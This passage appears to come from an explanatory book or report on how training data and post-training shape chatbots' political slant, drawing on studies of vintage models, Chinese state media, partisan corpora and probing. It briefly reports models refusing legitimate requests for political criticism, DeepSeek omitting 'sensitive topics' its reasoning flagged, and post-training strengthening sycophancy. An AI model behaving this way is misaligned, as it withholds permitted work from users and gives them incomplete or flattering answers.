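The study recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Before learning which kind of model they would talk to, participants rated how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave separate ratings for people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago.

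After a short conversation, participants played a game in which they predicted the model's moral judgments. Each question was an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Participants guessed whether the model would call the behavior good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. They had up to three attempts at each of four questions and received a score after each attempt. They then talked to the model again and repeated the ratings. The session typically took 22 minutes.

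The researchers subtracted the rating for people 100 years ago from the rating for people today, so a negative number means the participant sees a decline. They did the same for ratings of how well people live up to their values.

| | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people's values 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Perceived change in values since then | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
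| Perceived change in behaviour since then | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.86 | −0.65 |
| Share who think people value morality less today | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

Among people who talked to talkie, the perceived decline in values disappeared. The change was 0.79 points larger than in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Participants' ratings of people today hardly changed, so the decline disappeared because they had lowered their opinion of the past.

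Their opinion of people 20 years ago also fell somewhat more than in the other group, although talkie has no information about that period. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their rating for a century ago then adjusted their ratings for the years in between. Most participants did not report changing their own values. Some wrote that they had become more aware of how much moral judgments depend on the era.

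It is harder to tell whether the participants' new picture of the past was more accurate. The surveys and experiments behind the illusion don't go back a century, so unlike for vaccinations, there is no official figure to compare it with. The conversations with talkie were also a selected sample, because the researchers deliberately chose morally contested subjects. When asked about interracial marriage, for example, talkie answered that it is unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony. Participants' own questions were often about women's rights, race and homosexuality.

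On subjects like these, the views of 1930 look worst to most people today. But the ratings were about kindness and honesty, and someone can hold terrible views about race and still return a lost wallet. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that these subjects may have caused part of the change. If so, participants may have replaced one selective picture of the past with another.

The experiment also can't show that talkie's cutoff caused the effect. Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in style, and it is smaller, less capable and harder to predict. Participants also knew they were talking to a model with a 1930 cutoff, and when the same questions came up again, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The second ratings came only minutes after the conversation, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

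Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with talkie's modern twin as the control, so that both models would have the same size and design. In May 2026, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered the twin only as a pretrained model, so researchers might have to turn it into a chatbot first. They could also compare models with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish vintage models, mentions one such family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If the cutoff matters, people's opinions of the past should depend on which of these models they talk to.

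## State-controlled news in the training data of chatbots

The teams behind vintage models choose the training text, whereas developers of commercial chatbots mostly gather whatever is on the web. In many countries, the government strongly influences what is published there. It can flood the web with favourable text, and it can reduce criticism by deleting it or making people afraid to write it. These are different selection rules, but they can leave a corpus with the same slant, a systematic tendency to favour one side.

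Suppose independent writers have published 200 articles about a government, half of them favourable.

| What the government does | Favourable articles | Critical articles | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Has 300 more favourable articles published | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Deletes three in four critical articles | 100 | 25 | 80% |

The deletions work like Anna's channel, which dropped three in four bad reports about the clinic. After either deletion or flooding, a model that learns to predict the articles will give a favourable one a probability of 80%. Flooding is easier to repair, though, because all 100 critical articles are still in the data, and developers who can recognise the 300 added articles can discard them. After the deletions, repeating the 25 surviving critical articles could restore their 50% share, but not the content of the 75 deleted ones.

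### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, studied the removal of content before chatbots became popular. They compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it and makes editors register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, editors may cite only government outlets. The site had no page about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989 and returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one.

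China's censors also blocked Wikipedia in 2005, and even contributors who could still reach the site then wrote less because they had fewer readers. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers who needed a lot of Chinese text.

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from the two sites. This older technique turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar company get similar lists. For each political word $t$, they calculated

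$$s(t)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b),$$

where $A$ is a set of positive words and $B$ a set of negative ones. The cosine is higher the more alike two lists are, so a word scores above zero if its list is closer to those of the positive words. They did this once with the vocabulary of Chinese propaganda, which contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, and once with a general dictionary of praise and blame. The table shows the gap between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations. A positive number means that Baidu Baike was more favourable.

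| Subject | Propaganda vocabulary | General praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Activists and dissidents, in the last row, are an exception to the pattern: they came out worse in Baidu Baike by one measure and better by the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about them to give a clear result. Of the 18 people they checked, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, though Wikipedia is much smaller. Removing text about a person may therefore leave a model with hardly any lean for or against them, whereas flooding would have produced a strong one.

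They also built programs that sort news headlines into positive and negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings. The best ones were almost equally accurate on new headlines, at 83% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 82% with Wikipedia's, but they made different mistakes, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. The Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

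Yang and Roberts treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation of an uncensored Baidu Baike, but they can't attribute all the differences between the two sites to censorship, because the sites also have different contributors.

### The government's words on other people's websites

Both researchers later joined a team that looked for flooding. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) reports six linked studies that follow state-controlled news from the web to the answers of American chatbots. The team started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideology. They call both kinds "state-coordinated".

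The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from a public archive of web pages. Of the corpus's 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long runs of words with a state-coordinated article. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

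Documents containing state text outnumber those containing text from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 12 to 1 when the researchers count copies of both. The team's other figure, about 41 to 1, is less fair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by blocking a list of state outlets. The makers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates, but deduplication misses most of these pages because they copy only some passages and mix them with other material. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, a member of the team, says that language models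 "separate the message from the messenger". A chatbot's user usually sees no source, so they can't discount a story because of who printed it, as a newspaper reader can.

Flooding and removal also affect English text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another open corpus for state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. It jumped again in 2024, mainly because independent publishers had asked web crawlers not to collect their pages, a kind of removal that involved no censor.

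These figures depend partly on Li and colleagues' decision to classify outlets by their status in 2025, when US government broadcasters such as Voice of America moved into the controlled group. With the labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. In Uyghur, which has far less text online, state media made up 17.8%.

The training data of ChatGPT and Claude is secret, so the second study by Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state news in the models themselves. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the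 ordinary ones. The openings of the state phrases had a wider variety of endings on the web, so these phrases were not easier to guess.

This is good evidence that the models' training data contained such phrases. It doesn't show where the phrases came from, because critics quote official slogans too. It also doesn't show that training on them changed any of the models' answers.

### Llama 2 after 6,400 articles

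The third study tested whether state news can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random set of web pages of similar length, from which the team had removed state-coordinated text.

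Every version, and a copy of Llama 2 trained on no extra Chinese text, then received the same training, mostly in English, to follow instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the copy's. If the extra training on Chinese text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, Llama 2 gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, it answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democracy. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China was not an autocracy but had a hybrid system. The version with no extra Chinese text and the version trained on random web pages both answered that China was an autocracy.

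The unscripted news is the most useful control because it covers similar events under the same censorship. Scripted articles still had a larger effect, so something about the scripts matters, perhaps their repetitive wording. Random web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so, so part of the effect comes from Chinese web text in general. That text may reflect what ordinary people think, what they dare to write, or state phrasing that the team's filter missed.

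The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial chatbot. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article, the same team warns that text has more influence on a model when it comes later in training. The news came near the end of Llama 2's training, whereas a commercial model's training would probably mix it in with everything else. The effect was also weaker when the team used Chinese translations of the instruction examples, so later training can offset some of what a model learns from its corpus. The main result still held when the team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

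### One model, two languages

Llama 2's answers changed most in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. They changed less in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share fewer tokens (the pieces the model divides text into) with simplified Chinese, and less still in Korean, which shares even fewer. Its English answers also changed somewhat.

A model's answer can depend on the language of the question because that language is part of the context from which the model predicts text. Suppose a corpus has 900 English passages about a leader, 30% of them favourable, and 100 Chinese ones, 80% of them favourable. A model that ignored language would predict the overall rate of 35% every time, but it would get a better training score by predicting 30% in English and 80% in Chinese. Real models carry some information across languages, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example.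 *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the same mechanism for disputed islands in the Aegean Sea, where Turkish texts may more often support Turkey's claim and Greek texts Greece's.

If commercial models learned from Chinese state news, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the answers' original languages, then chose the one more favourable to the subject of the question. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is about what guessing would produce.

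The 52.8% average covers many questions on which most assistants preferred the Chinese answer and many on which most preferred the English one. In a larger version with a language model as the judge, several chatbots also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. The slant may therefore extend to governments that Chinese news treats well, but apparently not to all governments.

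In the larger version's comparison of models, the Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, and both answers in a pair could still be critical.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. In a separate sample of Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, often for school or work. Some of that writing may end up on the web and then in the training data of later models.

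*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports a broader test, in which 11 models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt mattered about three times as much as the choice of model. But no language had a consistent political lean, because its effect depended almost entirely on the topic. Different wordings of the prompt accounted for 88% of the variation, so a single pair of answers, like those that circulate on social media, is very weak evidence. Waight and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over many questions.

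### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so its media are an important source of text in that language. The team asked four models roughly 130 questions per country, in English and in the local language, about the country, its institutions and its leaders. They compared the results with an index of press freedom.

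In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or the local ones were slightly less favourable. With one exception among the models, the general pattern remained when the researchers used other measures of media freedom, and when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

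To check whether models are just more polite in some languages, the team also asked them about the United States and China in each local language. If politeness explained the result, these answers should have followed the same pattern. They mostly didn't, although answers in the languages of less free countries were also somewhat more favorable to China.

By the time *Nature* published the paper in May 2026, the models it tested were out of date, so the team reran the studies on newer ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers were was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Every model's answers were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state phrases much more often than the old ones. The pattern persisted after two years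 of progress, but even a correlation this strong doesn't show what causes it.

### What else could explain the pattern

People in countries with controlled media may simply like their governments more, or say so more often, and models may reflect that. Some evidence suggests this happens even without censorship. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Each language's score was agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, so the models sided with Ukraine in both languages, but much less strongly in Russian.

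After Ukrainian, the languages that produced the most pro-Ukrainian answers were Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian and Polish. The Baltic countries have a fairly free press, and their people have their own reasons to fear Russia. Across 35 countries, the balance between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian answers correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may have contributed, but did not trace any of it.

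For China, the Llama experiment is evidence that ordinary opinion isn't the whole explanation, because scripted news had more effect than random web pages. Nobody has run a similar experiment for the other 37 countries. State control is also hard to separate from public opinion, since people who read only state news may come to believe it, and people who don't believe it may be afraid to say so online.

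The pattern in the sixth study could also arise if a model writes vaguer answers in languages it handles less well. A vague answer in Turkmen would look more favorable than a harsh English answer about Turkmenistan's government, while a vague answer in Norwegian would look less favorable than a positive English answer about Norway's. Press freedom would then predict the results even if state media had no influence. Chupilkin's scale has a similar weakness, because a model that could not interpret any of the statements would score about zero, which looks pro-Russian next to −70.

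Waight and colleagues partly guarded against this by leaving out languages that GPT-4o translated badly. They also found a larger gap between Chinese and English in more capable models, which should have had less trouble with Chinese. The pattern across countries persisted in the newer models too. So vagueness probably isn't the main cause, but it may add to the gap in languages with little text online.

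Translation and the use of language models as judges are less worrying. The team showed the judges every pair in both languages, which should cancel out most of the effect of translation. The human assistants found the same gap for GPT-3.5 as the automatic judge. The results hardly changed when the team corrected the automatic judgments against a sample of human ones, or when they used GPT-4o instead of Claude to judge Claude's answers.

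Developers' choices can affect how a model treats a government. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report for *Fortune*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes how the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, tested ten models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country that restricts it, such as Thailand or Saudi Arabia, and 14% when the target was in a freer country. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi. Commercial models probably train on much of the same web text, so differences this large more likely come from post-training.

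A rule against criticising Xi would presumably apply in every language, however, so it doesn't easily explain why the same model rates him more favourably in Chinese. Both influences seem to affect the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Waight and colleagues found that its R1 model was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, found that DeepSeek's model also rated Xi higher in simplified Chinese than in English. When asked to rate him, it regularly wrote in its visible reasoning that it should avoid "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and then left them out of its answer. Yet it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, perhaps because much of its training text was in English.

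## Models trained on partisan text, and what later training changes

A model can pick up a slant from text that no government controls. In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) built six corpora of about the same size from news articles and posts on Reddit, a large discussion site. The three news corpora were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, and the three Reddit corpora came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. After screening out hateful text, they continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus separately.

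The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Because RoBERTa can fill in a missing word but can't hold a conversation, they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree".

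Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most changes were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved that score by 1.60 points and the news corpora by 0.64. Training for longer, or on more text of the same kind, did not push the model to the extremes. One would expect this if a model moves towards the mix of views in its corpus and stops there.

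Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. On one of two hate speech tests, all four versions scored between 88.3% and 88.8%. But they differed in whom they protected:

| Hate speech aimed at | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
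| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The gaps are only a point or two, and the last row doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since the version trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst at detecting hatred of men.

The misinformation detectors were stricter with the other side's media. For example, Donald Trump falsely said that crime was reaching record levels, and Bernie Sanders made a false claim about water prices in Flint, Michigan. The original RoBERTa flagged both claims as false, but the left-trained versions flagged only Trump's and the right-trained versions flagged only Sanders's.

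When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan versions of the model, the group scored 90.9% on detecting misinformation, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan version and 88.8% for the original. Combining several models often helps even if they all lean the same way, and the study compared the group only with single models, so it is unclear how much the political differences contributed.

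### Where chatbots lean depends on the test

RoBERTa is very small by today's standards. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that most larger post-trained models score as economically left and socially liberal on the same quiz, but it warns against treating this as proof that every model has a stable preference.

People see a similar lean in models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

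More concrete questions can give a different result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on Swiss politics in two ways. On a voter questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. On real referendum proposals, they agreed most with parties of the centre. Two of the models voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so their apparent political position was mostly a tendency to reject change.

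### Counting left and right in the training text

A quiz also can't show where a model's slant came from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text itself in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, later revised). Few developers publish their training text, so the researchers chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora are public and largely separate.

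They drew documents at random, 500,000 from one large corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding sections on code and mathematics and non-English documents. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the models disagreed, one of them decided the label. "Neutral" included both nonpolitical text and political text that took no clear side.

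| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
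| Comparisons of answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

These figures may understate the imbalance. On news articles labelled by people, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they identified the same shares in Dolma 3 and had no false positives, Anna's correction (dividing each count by its pass rate) would raise the ratio from 1.8 to about 2.3. To check the direction of the imbalance without a classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from news outlets with a known leaning and again found more from the left.

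They then compared what each corpus supports with what its model supports, on eight issues such as migration and welfare. For the corpus, they counted the documents supporting a policy, $S$, and those opposing it, $O$, and calculated

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help people choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, 30 times per version, because a small change of wording can reverse an answer.

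The correlation between a model's positions and those of its corpus averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was at least 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the first post-training stage. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, because many of its answers were unusable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. All the corpora take the same side on every issue, and the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The result fits the idea that models get their positions from their training text, but it can't show that they do. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the text and keep everything else the same, as Feng and colleagues did with partisan news and Waight and colleagues did with Chinese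 state news.

### Does post-training remove a slant or cover it?

A chatbot that gives balanced answers may no longer have a slant, or later training may have hidden it. Its answers alone can't show which is true, so researchers examine the model's internals.

As a model reads, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read something off such a list. It multiplies each number $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

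$$s=\sum_i w_i h_i .$$

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to give Republican tweets high scores and Democratic ones low scores. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. These two figures measure different things, and many tweets contain no political clue, but the model's activations clearly contain more information about party than its direct answers do.

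A probe can't show whether the model uses this information when it writes, so researchers test that by steering. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the list of numbers, which pushes the score up or down, and see whether the text changes. In Tam's experiment, the model completed the sentence "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Asked where to move to, it suggested places like Portland and Seattle when steered left and Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on buying a car didn't change. Steering was unreliable, though. A sentence about repealing Obamacare became a warning against repeal in both directions.

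*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares this assistant version of Llama with its base model, the model before post-training. Tam gave both 84 unfinished sentences. The base model wrote in whatever voice the sentence suggested. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own words, called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege", and called Medicare for All a disaster. The assistant version described the Foundation from outside and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The assistant version's partisan scores ranged from about 0 to 0.4, while the base model's ranged from −0.5 to 1.25.

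Tam then steered both versions with narrower patterns found inside the assistant version, such as one linked to attacks on Joe Biden. When Tam strengthened this pattern, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". The assistant still described them neutrally, even though its partisan score had risen by the same amount. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model produces.

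"Cut" seems too strong, because steering did change the assistant's text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The results may differ because post-training made the model's wording resistant to small interventions but not to large ones. At the highest strength in the second paper, the two narrow political patterns moved the score by at most 1.5 points, whereas the full set of weights moved it by 12.

Tam also fitted the probe only to the assistant version, and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning. The result comes from one small model from 2024, and it may not hold for other models, because other developers use different post-training methods and some want a chatbot with a distinctive voice.

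Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, used a simpler method that works on any open model. They measured how surprising models find the texts of different parties, much as the teams behind the vintage models did with events after 1913 or 1930. Their measure is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{-\frac1L\log_2 p(\text{text})},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is about as uncertain, at each step, as if it had to choose between 25 equally likely tokens.

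The study covered five base models and the assistant version of each. Across party programmes in ten languages, the social democrats' text was usually the easiest for the models to predict and the nationalists' the hardest. In speeches from the European Parliament, the big centre-left and centre-right groups were both easy to predict, while the Greens, the liberals and the radical left were harder, so predictability did not change steadily from left to right.

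Post-training hardly changed the relative differences in perplexity between political groups. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 25.2 for the centre-left group and 30.8 for members without a group, who were mostly from the far right. The assistant version had higher perplexities, 30.0 and 36.9, but the gap was still 23%, compared with 22% in the base version. Across parties, the perplexities of the models' base and assistant versions correlated at 0.97 or more.

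Lerner and Yvon conclude that models treat parties unequally because of pretraining. This is convincing for prediction, and the unequal treatment has practical effects, since the models also translated speeches from the harder-to-predict parties less well. The conclusion is less informative about opinions. A model may predict a party's speeches easily because big parties all talk in a similar way, and still give an answer that disagrees with the party when a user asks for an opinion.

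### The case for developers' choices

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that slant mostly enters during post-training. They compared the base and assistant versions of seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, on disputes between two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles, and also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. They kept only the scenarios in which the models' preferences usually reversed when the question did.

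Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most. Its base model was close to neutral, with average odds equivalent to siding with China 46% of the time, compared with 95% for the assistant version. Telling the assistant to be neutral lowered its preference for China from about 96% to 80% on the question of who was more justified. The assistant also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over another called Bretherland, so it was not only repeating training text about China.

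The results for the other models are less clear. Six of the seven moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's home country, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and Yi moved slightly against it. Bladon and Bent exclude one base model from their claim of neutrality because it behaved differently from the others.

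They also acknowledge that a base model might have a preference that the test can't reveal. Tam's examples suggest that the side a base model takes depends on the opening words, so a scenario that treats two countries evenly would not prompt it to take either side. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics on which a corpus full of state news would probably have the most influence.

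Bladon and Bent's study doesn't contradict the Llama experiment of Waight and colleagues. Waight and colleagues varied the Chinese text and kept the later training the same, while Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training. The answers changed in both studies.

One common form of post-training shows how the two influences combine. It uses a reward model, a program that scores answers. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores while holding it close to the pretrained model. If this succeeds completely, then for any two answers $A$ and $B$,

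$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(A)}{p_{\text{after}}(B)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(A)}{p_{\text{before}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. A small difference in scores can make the model give one answer almost every time. Suppose the model is undecided at first, $A$ scores 0.3 higher than $B$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The last term is then 3, and the probability of $A$ rises from 50% to 95%, about as large a change as the one in Qwen.

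The first term on the right comes from pretraining. The pretraining corpus can also affect the second, even though that term looks like the developer's choice, because reward models usually start out as pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep some of the values they learned in pretraining, even after training on many different sets of human preferences.

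Post-training can also strengthen a tendency that is barely present in the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models follow misleading hints in a question, such as a suggested answer. Base models almost never did, but they contained a weak version of the internal pattern behind this behaviour, and post-training made it three to five times stronger. Post-training may have similarly strengthened the political positions of OLMo 3, whose base model took the same positions as the assistant but less firmly.

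### Plans to rewrite the corpus

Some developers want to change the training text itself. In June 2025 Elon Musk, unhappy with how his company xAI's Grok model answered political questions, said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. In the May 2025 survey that Harrison describes, people saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies, although xAI promotes its commitment to unbiased answers.

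Nobody seems to have publicly compared a Grok trained on rewritten text with one trained on the original, so outsiders can't tell what the rewriting changed or how much of it xAI carried out.

Suppose a model is used to correct its own training corpus, in which 70% of the texts on some question repeat a common mistake and 30% give the right answer. The model will probably repeat the mistake. If it does, it will change the 30% to match, and the next model will be trained on texts that all agree. If the first model gives the right answer instead, the same process will remove the mistake. Either way, the next model will have less evidence to check the answer against, unless the developers keep the original texts.

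Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, now plans to train Grok on internal company data, and that Musk called the staff the AI's "parents". InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026) says Musk expects Grok to inherit the staff's ideas and beliefs, and thinks this will give it good values because he considers them some of the best people on Earth. The company has not said exactly which data it will use. Their work might teach a model a lot about rockets, but the staff of one rocket company would be a highly selected sample of human opinion.

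Milder editing is already routine. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter, balance and partly write the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5. Yet the Qwen 2.5 base model was close to neutral on China in Bladon and Bent's test. If the earlier assistants shared the Qwen 2.5 assistant's preference for China, too little of it reached the base model for that test to detect. Filtering also seems to have little effect on the balance between left and right. OLMo 3's late pretraining text is more heavily filtered than the rest, but its left-right ratio is 1.7 instead of 1.8.

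### Why equal amounts of left and right are not enough

Training on equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text might make a model fairer on questions of value. For example, people who agree on all the facts about the death penalty can still disagree about whether to keep it, and a good answer would cover the main reasons on each side.

Questions of fact are different. Suppose that 90% of left-leaning texts and 30% of right-leaning texts are correct about claim A, and that it is the other way round for claim B. A model that reproduces its corpus would then do as follows:

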